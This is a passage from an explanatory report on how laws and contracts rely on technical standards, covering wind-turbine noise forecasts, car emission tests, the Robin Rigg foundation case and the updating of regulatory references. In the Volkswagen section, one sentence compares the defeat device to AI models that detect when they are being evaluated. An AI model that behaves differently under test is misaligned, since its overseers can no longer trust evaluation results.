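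The LAI can only make recommendations, so each state had to order its own authorities to apply the guidance. BWE's *LAI-Hinweise (Interimsverfahren)* (2019) lists twelve states that did so between November 2017 and February 2019. During that period, the forecast for a planned turbine could depend on which state it was in.

Courts did not have to follow these orders. Under settled case law, the TA Lärm and the calculation method it names bind courts unless reliable advances in science and technology have made them outdated. Judges disagreed on whether that had happened. Of the 21 decisions from 2017 and 2018 in BWE's table, nine kept to the old method, four accepted the new guidance, and most of the others left the question open, in several cases because the wind farm met the limit under either method. The table does not support the claim North Rhine-Westphalia's environment ministry made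 in February 2018 that most courts already regarded ISO 9613-2 as outdated.

A decision by the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2024) further supported the new practice. An operator had challenged conditions in its permit for a turbine with a hub more than 160 metres high. The higher administrative court for Berlin and Brandenburg had rejected the claim for two independent reasons. First, the reference in the TA Lärm did not apply to such a turbine, because the standard covers only lower sources. Second, even if it did apply, that part of the TA Lärm had lost its legal effect because of scientific progress.

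The Federal Administrative Court refused to hear a further appeal because the operator had not addressed either reason. It added that an outdated rule stops being binding even if science has not produced a usable replacement. It did not decide whether individual states may replace a federal method with their own. Once a named method no longer applies, the authority and the applicant have to argue from expert evidence, much as they would under a general clause such as "state of the art".

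States also had to decide what to do about permits based on the old method, a question that also arises when regulators revise air-quality models. The answers that MULNV NRW's *Einführung der neuen LAI-Hinweise zum Schallimmissionsschutz bei Windkraftanlagen* (2018) gave to permit officials in North Rhine-Westphalia depended on the stage of the case:

| Situation | Method | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
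| Application still pending | Interim procedure | The developer may have to redo the forecast |
| Permit final | No recalculation | The operator keeps the permitted sound level |
| Permit under challenge in court | No recalculation, though a court in Düsseldorf took a different view | The permit holder does not suffer from the later change |
| Existing turbines near a new project | Interim procedure | Their noise may leave less room for the new turbines |
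| Check for harmful noise from an existing turbine | Interim procedure | The turbine may comply with its permit and still contribute to harmful noise |

The last row shows why it matters who carries the risk of a faulty method. If a turbine complies with its permit, the authority can act against it only by proving that the noise exceeds the limit and that this turbine is the cause. The ministry acknowledged that wind noise usually makes it impossible to check a limit of 35 dB(A) by measuring at the house. It expected few real violations, because earlier forecasts had usually included a safety margin of about 2.5 decibels. Some neighbours probably live with more noise than was originally forecast and have no practical way to prove it. Schleswig-Holstein went further and planned to recalculate the noise of every turbine it had permitted before 31 January 2018.

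ISO published a revised ISO 9613-2 in 2024, and DIN (2024) issued a German draft that September. The revision does not automatically apply to wind-farm permits, because the TA Lärm refers to the 1997 draft. A better standard can therefore affect permits only through an amendment to the TA Lärm, a state order or a court ruling.

### The laboratory cycle for cars

A manufacturer that wants to sell a car model in the EU needs type approval, which requires a representative car to pass a set of tests. In the test for emissions and fuel consumption, a driver follows a prescribed speed pattern on rollers in a laboratory while instruments analyse the exhaust. Until 2017 that pattern was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasted 1,180 seconds and covered about 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour, with gentle acceleration and long stretches at constant speed.

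A fixed cycle makes it possible to compare cars, which everyday driving doesn't. But the official figure also affected car taxes in many countries and counted towards the EU's carbon dioxide targets for manufacturers. The test rules let manufacturers lower it, for example by testing with a fully charged battery and using favourable tyres when they determined a car's rolling and air resistance.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracked the effect in its series *From Laboratory to Road* by comparing official figures with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. The records covered more than a million cars in several European countries. On average, real consumption was about 8% above the official figure for cars of 2001 and 39% above it for cars of 2017. A car with an official consumption of 5 litres per 100 kilometres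 would use about 5.4 litres if it dated from 2001 and almost 7 if it dated from 2017.

The growth of the gap is more informative than its size. The NEDC hardly changed during those years, so the gap must have grown mainly because cars and test preparations suited the test better and better. If the cycle had simply been too gentle, the gap would have been large from the start and roughly stable. Some of this was legitimate engineering, such as systems that switch off the engine at a standstill. These save fuel on the road too, but they save more in a test with a lot of idling.

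### Volkswagen's defeat device

Optimising a car for an emissions test is different from building it to detect the test. In 2013, with funding from the ICCT, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the laboratory tests for approval.

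In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that software in some Volkswagen cars used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to detect a laboratory test. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

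American and European law already banned "defeat devices", which reduce the effect of emission controls in normal use. The Volkswagen case shows that such a ban is hard to enforce if the authority only examines cars under test conditions. The laboratories had measured correctly, so better instruments would have produced the same result. The software was exposed by a measurement in a situation it did not identify as a test. The same problem arises with AI models that can detect when they are being evaluated.

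Manufacturers also argued that some software reduced emission controls to protect the engine. In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-693/18 that a system which improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device even if its use on the road helps prevent wear or clogging. An exception applies only where the device protects the engine from sudden and exceptional damage.

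### WLTP and tests on the road

The EU had been working on better tests before the scandal. The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) applied to new car models from September 2017 and to almost all new cars from September 2018. Its cycle lasts 30 minutes, covers about 23 kilometres and reaches 131 kilometres per hour. The rules for preparing the car are also stricter, and the result accounts for optional equipment that adds weight or air resistance.

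At first the gap fell sharply. The ICCT's analysis of German drivers' data found that real consumption was about 8% above the WLTP figure for 2018 cars. By 2022 the difference had risen to about 14%, so the new procedure was starting to become less realistic, as the old one had.

The EU also has better data for checking, because new cars now carry meters that record their actual fuel consumption. The European Commission published the first large analysis in 2024, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used about 24% more fuel than their official figure and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted on average three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as in the test, largely because their owners charged them much less often than the official calculation assumed. The EU has since tightened that assumption in steps, starting in 2025. The on-board data come from different sources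 and a different sample than the ICCT's, so the two gaps are not directly comparable, but for ordinary cars both are far smaller than the NEDC's gap was in its last years.

For pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, the EU added a Real Driving Emissions test. A driver takes the car on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, in town, on country roads and on a motorway, with a portable analyser attached to the exhaust. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so software cannot recognise the test by a fixed speed pattern. The rules set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, however, and a manufacturer could still design a car that emits more outside them. Two trips with the same car also give different results. Regulators therefore kept the laboratory test, which is easier to repeat, and use the road test to check that the laboratory result holds in real driving.

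### Accredited laboratories and comparison tests

A prescribed method also needs people who can carry it out. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, covers matters such as staff training, calibrated instruments, impartiality and the estimation of uncertainty. An accreditation body inspects a laboratory against the standard and confirms which kinds of tests it can perform. The firm that Engelen and Wenzel worked for had accreditation for measuring noise and odours at two of its sites.

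Permitting authorities can require measuring bodies to prove their competence. *Messvorschrift Schalldämmmaßnahmen* (2013), a rule from the German maritime agency BSH on measuring how well noise-reduction measures work under water, requires accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 or a similar qualification. The LAI's guidance on wind turbines accepts regular participation in interlaboratory comparisons as evidence of competence.

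BWE's *Kurzbericht Ringversuch Schall und Schatten* (2024) describes a comparison between offices that write noise forecasts. Most results were close to each other and to the expected values, but a small share of participants deviated significantly. Results varied more for existing noise from a biogas plant than for the turbines. Forecasts need such checks because permitting authorities have sometimes been unsure whether the forecasts they received followed the standard, as Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Arbeitshilfe Prüfung Schallimmissionsprognosen Windkraftanlagen* (2018) noted. A draft guideline on wind turbines in DIN's catalogue includes test problems for the same purpose.

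The comparison shows only that different offices apply the method in the same way, although BWE also takes their agreement as evidence that the method is accurate. If ten offices had used the alternative method on the wind farm above, they could all have arrived at 37 dB(A) and been wrong by more than 2 decibels. Only measurements at real turbines revealed the error, just as only measurements on real roads revealed Volkswagen's software. Similarly, two laboratories that follow the same AI evaluation protocol may agree closely on a score that is a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

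### What an approval should do with uncertainty

Every measurement and forecast has some uncertainty, and an approval rule has to decide who benefits from it. German noise law does this explicitly for forecasts. The LAI's guidance combines three sources of uncertainty, each as a standard deviation:

σ<sub>total</sub> = √(σ<sub>R</sub>² + σ<sub>P</sub>² + σ<sub>Prog</sub>²)

σ<sub>R</sub> is the uncertainty of measuring a turbine's sound, usually 0.5 decibels. σ<sub>P</sub> is the variation between turbines of the same type, for which the guidance assumes 1.2 decibels unless at least three turbines have been measured. σ<sub>Prog</sub> is the uncertainty of the calculation method, which the guidance puts at 1 decibel for the interim procedure, compared with 1.5 for the alternative method. The total is 1.64 decibels. Multiplying it by 1.28 gives a margin of 2.1 decibels, which the applicant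 has to add to the forecast. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true level will then be below the result with a probability of 90%.

The rule gives manufacturers a reason to test more. If measurements at three turbines show that their noise levels vary by only 0.5 decibels, the margin shrinks from 2.1 to about 1.6 decibels, which may allow another turbine to run at night.

Once the turbine is running, uncertainty counts in the operator's favour. The TA Lärm requires an authority checking for violations to subtract 3 decibels from the measured level. With a limit of 40 decibels, a forecast of 39 can stop a project once a precautionary margin is added, while a measured level of 42 at an existing installation does not count as a violation. The rules differ because the developer can still choose a quieter operating mode at little cost before construction, whereas afterwards the authority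 has to justify interfering with an existing permit. The neighbour, however, hears the same noise in both cases. The margin on forecasts has also been challenged, and in 2009 an administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein held that the TA Lärm did not allow it.

A margin helps against random errors, but it can't correct the results of a method that is wrong in one direction. The alternative method came with a margin of at least 1.9 decibels for its own uncertainty. Engelen and Wenzel found that this covered the error up to about 500 metres from the turbines, while at 1,000 metres the average error downwind was more than twice as large. This was partly because the margin came from the standard's accuracy estimate, which applied to low sources. An approval rule should therefore base its margin on tests under the conditions in which the method will be used, and require new tests when the method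 is used outside its tested range.

The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares that a product has passed or failed to document its decision rule, meaning the way it took uncertainty into account. The standard does not settle what the rule should be, which is partly a political question, as the road tests for cars showed.

Here the Commission added the margin to the limit itself. Diesel cars may emit 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, but from 2017 new models could emit 2.1 times as much in the road test, or 168 milligrams. The Commission justified this partly by the uncertainty of portable instruments and partly by the time manufacturers needed to adapt. It later reduced the factor to 1.43 and then to 1.1, as the instruments improved and the transition period ended.

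Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had in effect raised a limit that only the EU's legislators could change. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it did not rule on when a technical allowance for uncertainty becomes a new limit.

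## Standards in contracts

An authority sets the terms of a permit or type approval, but the parties to a contract choose their own. They can agree in advance on who pays if a standard turns out to be wrong or goes out of date. Often they don't, and a court has to decide who pays based on documents that several people wrote for different purposes.

### What the contract has to settle

Under the World Bank's 2010 standard contract for industrial plant, which the French development bank AFD (2025) adapted for its own projects, a reference to a standard means the edition current 28 days before the bidding deadline, unless the contract says otherwise. Bidders therefore know which text to price. If a new edition appears during the work, the contractor applies it only with the customer's approval, and the parties treat it as a change to the project that can alter the price and schedule.

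Construction contracts often use the same cut-off date for new legislation. FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2010), a model contract from the international federation of consulting engineers, raises or lowers the price if a change in the law after that date alters the contractor's costs.

German law has a different default for contracts that do not specify an edition. Architektenkammer NRW's *Rechtliche Bedeutung von anerkannten Regeln der Technik* (2026), a guide from a regional chamber of architects, explains that the work must meet the generally accepted rules of technology at acceptance, when the client formally takes it over. If the rules change during construction, the architect must tell the client about the risks of the old method and the cost of the new one. The client then decides, and may owe an extra fee for redesign.

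The World Bank form also sets out what happens if the finished plant fails its test. Suppose a pumping station has a guaranteed output of 1,000 cubic metres an hour and a minimum of 950. If it delivers 970 in the test, the contractor can improve it and repeat the test, or pay a sum fixed in the contract for the missing 30. If it delivers 940, the contractor has to improve it at its own expense. The result can depend on how output is measured, as with wind-farm noise.

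Finally, a large contract consists of many documents, so the parties usually rank them to determine which one prevails if two conflict. In a case about a wrong number in a technical standard, the parties disputed such a ranking, among other points.

### The wrong value at Robin Rigg

In May 2006 the energy company E.ON invited bids for the foundations of 60 turbines at Robin Rigg, an offshore wind farm in the Solway Firth, between England and Scotland. The Danish contractor MT Højgaard won the contract. Each foundation had a steel pile in the seabed and a wider steel sleeve, weighing about 120 tonnes, that fitted over the top of the pile and carried the turbine tower. Grout, a cement-like material, filled the 75-millimetre gap between pile and sleeve and had to stop the sleeve from sliding down.

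Designers can strengthen such a joint with shear keys, small beads of weld that project into the grout, but the keys can also make the steel and grout wear out sooner. Six of the eight offshore wind farms that already used this type of joint had no shear keys.

E.ON's technical requirements called for a design in accordance with DNV-OS-J101, or J101 for short, a standard that the Norwegian certification company Det Norske Veritas (DNV) had published in June 2004. The Court of Appeal's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate and Renewables* (2015) describes the formula it contained for the strength of a joint without shear keys:

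τ = μ × (E / K) × (δ / R)

Here τ is the friction strength per unit of surface area, μ the coefficient of friction, E the stiffness of steel, K a factor for the joint's dimensions, R the outer radius of the pile and δ the height of the tiny irregularities on the steel surface. When the sleeve begins to slip, these irregularities push the surfaces apart. The steel resists, and the resulting pressure creates friction. On a larger pile, the same irregularities stretch the steel proportionally less, so they produce less pressure.

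J101 set δ at 0.00037 × R for rolled steel, although the roughness of steel does not grow with the size of the pile. R then cancels out of the last term, so the formula no longer accounts for a wide pile gripping less well than a narrow one. At Robin Rigg, where the radius was about 2.15 metres, the rule gave irregularities of 0.8 millimetres. DNV later found that the value was too high by a factor of about ten, so the calculated friction strength was too high by the same factor.

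MT Højgaard's designer, the engineering firm Rambøll, used the formula and concluded that friction was more than sufficient, so it left out the shear keys. MT Højgaard had also hired DNV to certify the design, and DNV approved it. The contractor finished the foundations in February 2009. Later that year similar joints began to slip at Egmond aan Zee, a Dutch wind farm. DNV reviewed its standard, found the error and warned the industry on 28 September. The sleeves at Robin Rigg began to slide in April 2010.

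A DNV manager wrote in Offshore Engineer's *New solutions for grouted connections* that other standards for similar joints had neglected effects of scale, as J101 had. A DNV-led research project, summarised in *Design of grouted connections* (2012), confirmed that diameter and surface tolerances affect the joints' strength more than existing standards allowed for.

DNV corrected J101, but the contract referred to the 2004 edition. An undated reference would not have helped either, because the foundations were already in place when DNV found the error.

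### Three judgments

E.ON and MT Højgaard agreed to repair the foundations first and settle afterwards who should pay the agreed cost of €26.25 million. Liability depended on one sentence in the technical requirements, under which the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement".

The High Court decided for E.ON in April 2014. Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart found that the designers had not been negligent, because a competent engineer could reasonably rely on J101 and its value for δ. But he held that the sentence required MT Højgaard to deliver foundations that lasted 20 years, in addition to complying with the standard. The foundations had not lasted, so MT Højgaard was in breach of contract even though it had worked carefully.

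In April 2015 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Most of the technical requirements specified a "design life" of 20 years, which is a weaker promise than an actual life of 20 years. J101 allows a yearly probability of failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for each structure. At the upper end, if failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 foundations fails within 20 years is about 11%, even if the standard contains no mistake. Lord Justice Jackson reasoned that nobody would use such a standard to deliver a guaranteed lifetime.

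He also looked at the ranking of the documents. The general conditions, which ranked above the technical requirements, mainly demanded professional care, good industry practice and compliance with recognised standards. If the parties had intended a guarantee, he would have expected to find it there. A contractor would have had to include the cost of a guarantee in its bid, so the customer should have made the requirement clear. He found two paragraphs deep in a technical document "too slender a thread" to support such a heavy obligation.

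E.ON also argued that MT Højgaard had breached a requirement to show "with test data" that a joint without shear keys could carry the load, because it had only done calculations. The High Court had excused the lack of tests because the winning bid already described a design without keys. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the bid ranked last among the contract documents and only stated an intention. It also held that approval by E.ON's engineer or by DNV could not release the contractor from the duty to test. However, the trial judge had heard conflicting expert evidence and was not persuaded that tests would have revealed the weakness. E.ON had therefore not shown that the breach caused any loss, and it received £10 in nominal damages.

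In August 2017 the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the High Court's result. The court's summary of the judgment, *MT Højgaard A/S (Respondent) v E.ON Climate & Renewables* (2017), gives two possible readings of the disputed sentence. It might promise that the foundations would last 20 years, or only that their design could objectively be expected to last that long. The judges saw some merit in the narrower reading but did not have to choose, because the foundations had failed almost at once and a design with a tenth of the calculated friction could not be expected to last 20 years.

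MT Højgaard also argued that a 20-year promise did not fit with another part of the contract, which may have limited its liability to defects appearing within two years. The law firm HFW explains that this argument did not help the contractor because the joints had slipped within the two years.

The Supreme Court found no conflict between the promise and the duty to follow J101. The contract described its technical requirements as a minimum and required the contractor to identify where the design had to be more rigorous. MT Højgaard could have improved on the standard without breaching the contract, for example by adding shear keys, which experts on both sides agreed would have prevented the failure. Keating Chambers' *Fitness for Purpose* (2017), from the chambers of E.ON's barristers, summarises the principle that where a contract contains two different requirements, the more demanding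 one prevails and the other counts as a minimum. The ranking of documents therefore mattered little, because it matters only where they are inconsistent.

### Who carries the risk of a wrong standard

The contractor, MT Højgaard, had to pay because it had promised a result, regardless of who was best placed to find the error. E.ON had prescribed the standard, DNV had written it, and MT Højgaard's designers had used it with ordinary professional care. According to CMS's *MT Højgaard*, a law firm's commentary, the court took the general view that a contractor can be expected to bear the risk if it agrees to a design that cannot meet the criteria it has also accepted.

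Canadian courts had reached similar results. In 1966 the Supreme Court of Canada held a roofer liable under a five-year guarantee of a weathertight roof, even though the roof leaked because of a material the customer had specified. In 2012 an appeal court in British Columbia ruled the same way in a case about water pipes with an unsuitable coating. It also stated the general rule that a contractor is not responsible for defects caused by the owner's specification unless the contractor guarantees fitness for a particular purpose or the owner relied on the contractor's skill and judgment.

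In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1918 decision in *United States v. Spearin* similarly protects a contractor who builds to the owner's detailed plans. The protection is weaker if the contractor designs the work, as MT Højgaard did. German law is closer to the English result. According to Architektenkammer NRW, work that does not function is defective even if it complies with every accepted rule of technology.

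The English result is open to reasonable objections. Lord Justice Jackson had asked what the contractor should have done beyond following J101 and received no clear answer. A contractor that cannot find an error in a standard can only raise its price to cover errors in general, and professional liability insurance usually covers negligence, not promises that bind the contractor regardless of fault. But E.ON could not have found the error either. It bought a finished design from a specialist and had been promised a 20-year lifetime. Without that promise, it would have paid for the whole repair.

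The publisher of a standard usually bears no responsibility for the results of its use. DNV's *Legal disclaimer*, which now accompanies downloads of its standards, states that the company is not responsible for the consequences of using them.

Parties who want a different result have to say so in the contract. CMS suggests that contractors add a clause saying that nothing in the technical schedules creates a duty beyond reasonable skill and care, and that customers state that the standards they name are only a minimum. Parties would face the same choice in a contract for an AI system that named a test protocol and also promised a level of performance in use.

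### A cybersecurity standard that moved

Improving a standard can also cause trouble. The contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires US defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information to protect their computer systems. The clause refers to a NIST catalogue of security requirements, Special Publication 800-171, instead of listing the measures itself.

Morrison Foerster's *A Sigh of Relief* explains that the clause originally referred to the version "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", unless the contracting officer authorised another. A solicitation is the government's invitation to bid. The edition was therefore fixed for each contract, but the requirement for new contracts changed whenever NIST published a revision. From February 2020, the version in effect was Revision 2.

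In spring 2024 NIST was about to publish Revision 3, which would have applied at once to every new solicitation. A company with one contract solicited in April and another in June would have had to meet Revision 2 for the first and Revision 3 for the second, probably on the same network. Revision 3 also left government agencies to set some values, such as how long a device may sit idle before it locks, and the Pentagon had not yet done so.

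On 2 May 2024, days before Revision 3 appeared, the Pentagon issued a class deviation, an order to contracting officers to use different wording in a whole class of contracts. The new clause named Revision 2. According to the legal alert *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), the deviation took effect immediately. The Pentagon wanted to give industry time for a more deliberate transition. Lockheed Martin told its suppliers in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD's “Just-in-Time” Class Deviation* (2024) that adopting the latest revision would be "a significant undertaking".

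Another obstacle was that the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the government's programme for assessing contractors' compliance, incorporates Revision 2 by date, as US federal rules require. If the clause alone had switched to a later edition, contractors would have had to meet one edition while assessors checked them against another.

The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, issued a further order in July 2026. The order, the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), confirms Revision 2 as the baseline and suspends the next phase of CMMC. That phase was due in November 2026 and would have expanded the use of outside assessors. Program offices can still ask for self-assessments. Contracting officers must amend open solicitations and remove the suspended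 requirements from existing contracts before extending them.

The current clause contains wording from both approaches. It requires compliance with "Revision 2" and links to that document, but keeps the old phrase about the version in effect at the time of the solicitation. Read literally, the two conflict, since NIST replaced Revision 2 in 2024. The order's statement about the baseline makes Revision 2 the sensible reading, but a drafter who changes an undated reference into a dated one should delete the words that made it undated.

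The clause lets a contractor ask the department's chief information officer to accept a different but equally effective security measure, or to agree that a requirement does not apply. This helps a company with an unusual system, but it does not update the general baseline. Revision 2 remains the minimum more than six years after its publication, although attackers' methods have changed.

### Frozen accounting rules

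Loan agreements have the same problem with accounting standards, and many deal with it in advance. Banks usually ask companies they lend to for covenants, which are promises about the company's finances. One common covenant limits debt to a multiple of yearly earnings. If the company exceeds the limit, the bank can demand repayment or, more often, charge for a waiver. The figures come from the company's accounts, so a change in accounting rules can cause a breach even when the business itself hasn't changed.

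This could have happened in 2019, when the international standard IFRS 16 changed how companies account for leases. Until then, a company with an ordinary lease on a shop or an aircraft recorded the rent as a yearly expense and showed no debt. IFRS 16 requires it to record the value of the future rent as a liability. Depreciation and interest replace the yearly rent expense, and the usual earnings measure, earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), excludes both.

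Suppose a retailer owes its banks €300 million and has promised to keep debt below 3.5 times EBITDA. It pays €20 million a year in rent on leases with ten years left. At a 5% interest rate, the present value of that rent is about €154 million.

| € million | Old lease rules | IFRS 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | 300 | 300 |
| Lease liability | 0 | 154 |
| Total debt | 300 | 454 |
| EBITDA | 100 | 120 |
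| Debt divided by EBITDA | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Limit of 3.5 | Met | Breached |

The retailer has the same shops, rent and cash as before. If the leases had only two years left, the change would instead lower the ratio, from 3.0 to 2.8, because the liability would be about €37 million. The company could then borrow more without breaking its promise, and the bank would have less protection than it negotiated.

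A "frozen GAAP" clause prevents both outcomes. It requires the parties to calculate the covenant under the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) in force when they signed, for the whole life of the loan, which is often five to seven years. Under the original defence clause, by contrast, each new NIST revision applied to the next contract.

To get this stability, the company has to keep a second set of calculations under rules that its published accounts no longer follow, and the bank can no longer check the covenant directly against those accounts. Some agreements therefore use current rules but let either side ask for new limits after a change, with the old rules applying until the two sides agree. For the retailer, a limit of about 4.4 under IFRS 16 would leave the same proportional headroom as 3.5 did before.

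Freezing also preserves the weaknesses of the old rules. The accounting bodies changed how companies report leases because companies could owe large, unavoidable lease payments that did not appear as debt. A bank that froze the rules in 2018 kept a covenant that did not count those payments, although it could still ask for separate information about them.

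## How references are kept up to date

A bank and a borrower can renegotiate a covenant when the accounting rules change, but a regulator needs a formal procedure to replace a dated reference in law. The choice of procedure affects how long the old method stays in force.

### Why agencies fall behind

In 2011, US federal regulations contained more than 9,500 references to standards, each tied to one edition until the responsible agency completed a new rulemaking. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises the others on procedure, examined the problem that year. Bremer, who wrote the underlying study, interviewed officials at twelve federal bodies and representatives of seven standards organisations.

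Officials mainly blamed the delays on a lack of staff and time. Someone has to notice the new edition, work out what has changed, decide whether the changes serve the purpose of the regulation and then take the proposal through public comment. Some agencies, including the workplace safety agency OSHA, have to follow extra procedural steps. OSHA has acknowledged that the standards in its rules quickly go out of date and that employers can then find it hard to obtain the old texts. The evidence comes from interviews, so it is more useful for explaining the delays than for measuring them.

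Agencies have found ways to limit the harm from outdated references. The Coast Guard approves equipment before manufacturers sell it, and it can accept a design that follows a newer standard if the manufacturer shows it is at least as effective as one that meets the regulation. OSHA inspects workplaces after the fact, so it can't approve anything in advance. It may instead record a "de minimis" violation, one with no direct effect on safety, though the employer still has a violation on file.

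Agencies can also use a faster procedure called a direct final rule, in which they skip the proposal and publish a rule that takes effect on a set date unless somebody objects. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually allows sixty days for objections and ignores frivolous ones. But a single serious objection can send the agency back to the ordinary procedure, so agencies avoid direct final rules for controversial changes.

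For toys, Congress made updating the default. When ASTM International revises its toy safety standard, it must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the new edition becomes binding 180 days later unless the Commission decides within 90 days that it doesn't improve safety. The 2023 edition became mandatory this way in April 2024. The reference updates almost as quickly as an undated one, but the Commission can still reject a revision. Bremer was wary of extending this model to every standard because agencies don't have the staff to evaluate every revision. She proposed that interested parties petition for an update and explain the changes, after which the agency could use a direct final rule.

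### Adopting each edition by rulemaking

Nuclear power plants in the United States have to follow the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which covers the design, construction and inspection of components. Section 50.55a of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations identifies the permitted editions. ASME now publishes one every two years, and the NRC's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026) explains how the agency handles them:

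1. NRC staff sit on ASME's committees and take part in the technical debate on each new provision.
2. They discuss the provisions with other specialists at the agency.
3. NRC management approves a position on each provision. The agency can accept it, attach a condition or leave it out, and has to justify anything it leaves out.
4. The agency publishes a proposed rule, considers comments and issues the final rule.

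The conditions let the NRC control the content. ASME's 2023 edition dropped several bans on using mechanical clamps on pipes, partly because the NRC had allowed them at individual plants. The NRC proposes to keep the bans. One of its approvals was for a discharge line that did not affect the system's ability to remove heat, and the agency doesn't want plants to use clamps on many joints of the same system without a separate review.

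The NRC and ASME also influence each other's rules. Since 2002 the NRC had required certain inspectors to renew their certification every three years, although ASME allowed five. In August 2024 ASME sent the agency its reasons for dropping the stricter interval, including experience from other industries, and the NRC now proposes to drop it. ASME has also rewritten a provision on underwater welding so that it satisfies an NRC condition, and the agency no longer needs that condition for the new edition.

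The NRC adopted the 2021 edition of the ASME code through a final rule, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021–2022 Code Editions* (2024), published on 30 August 2024, about three years after the edition appeared. It proposed to adopt the 2023 edition in February 2026, when a newer one was already due under ASME's schedule. The regulations therefore lag by at least one edition, even though the NRC helps to write the code. The NRC estimates that the 2026 proposal would save the industry and the agency between $9.5 million and $11.7 million, depending on the discount rate.

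Between editions, ASME publishes "code cases", which offer alternatives to particular provisions. The NRC lists the acceptable ones in regulatory guides and incorporates the guides by reference. In July 2024, the NRC (2024) announced that it would use direct final rules for code cases that need no conditions and are unlikely to attract objections. The NRC (2025) published the first such rule on 26 September 2025 and gave the public until 25 November to object. The NRC (2026) confirmed that the rule took effect on 26 January 2026, four months after publication.

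A plant that can't wait may apply to use an alternative. It has to show that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that compliance would cause hardship without a compensating gain in safety. ASME posts errata on its website, but the NRC's rule refers to a particular text, so a plant may need the same approval before it applies a correction. An engineer who found a wrong value like the one in the offshore wind standard J101 could face the same obstacle.

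The regulations still include construction editions going back to 1963, so a new edition doesn't require operators to rebuild existing reactors. Inspection programmes do move to newer editions at intervals, traditionally every ten years.

### A list of preferred models

A company that wants to build a large factory or power station in an area with clean air must first show that its emissions won't push pollution above the legal limits. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to specify which computer models applicants should use. EPA does so in its Guideline on Air Quality Models, first published in 1978 and now Appendix W to one of its regulations.

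The law also requires a public conference on modelling about every three years. EPA uses these conferences to discuss improvements and to hold the hearing on any formal proposal. Applicants usually have a year after the final rule to change over.

The most important revision replaced the ISC3 model with AERMOD, which more realistically describes how the lowest layer of the atmosphere spreads a plume of smoke. EPA's *Revision to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2005) recounts the process. EPA proposed the change in April 2000. Independent reviewers supported the science, and developers had compared the model's results with field measurements. But nearly every commenter complained that AERMOD couldn't calculate downwash, which happens when wind flowing around a building drags the plume towards the ground, so companies would have had to run two models for the same chimney.

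The developers added a downwash calculation and tested the combined model again. EPA published the new performance data for comment in September 2003 and adopted AERMOD in November 2005. AERMOD replaced ISC3 a year later. The change took more than five and a half years from proposal to final rule and six and a half years until applicants had to use AERMOD. Some of that time went into improving the model, but meanwhile companies kept applying for permits using a model that EPA already considered inferior.

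EPA has since moved more of the testing of its air dispersion model, AERMOD, to before it proposes changes. Until 2018, the public saw changes to the model's scientific formulas only when a formal rulemaking began, and typically had one or two months to comment. According to EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024), the agency now releases possible changes as "alpha" and "beta" options in the software. Outside experts can try these on their own data while the options that count for permits stay the same.

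The additions in the 2024 revision included a way to model pollution from roads and a new method for estimating how much of the nitrogen oxides from a chimney turns into nitrogen dioxide. EPA proposed the revision in October 2023 and published the final rule about thirteen months later, on 29 November 2024. This period isn't quite comparable with the time AERMOD's first adoption took, because EPA was improving an accepted model and discussions had begun at a conference in 2019.

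Under the guideline, applicants may also use a model that isn't on the list if it gives results equivalent to the preferred model, if it performs better against measured air quality for the application in question, or if no preferred model exists. EPA's regional office has to approve the choice, and a central office, the Model Clearinghouse, checks that regions treat similar cases alike. An applicant with unusual terrain can therefore use a better method before the list changes, if it can pay for the evidence.

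EPA uses fixed dates and some discretion to move users to a revised version of Appendix W. After the 2017 revision, it gave most users one year and transport planners three, and let planners finish analyses they had started within that time. The 2024 revision also had a one-year transition, which ended on 29 November 2025, according to EPA's *2024 Appendix W Final Rule Webinar*. The agency postponed that rule's effective date from January to March 2025, according to its *Air Modeling* page.

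State regulators decide the details of the switch to a new version. Iowa's natural resources department (Iowa DNR, 2024) told applicants to start using the new version at once but let projects already under way continue with the old one. It had first run both versions and found that results in Iowa should not change unless an applicant used one of the new options.

### A new standard with an end date for the old one

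A cryptographic module is the software or hardware that encrypts data and protects the keys. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules that meet FIPS 140, a Federal Information Processing Standard. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews the results and issues a certificate.

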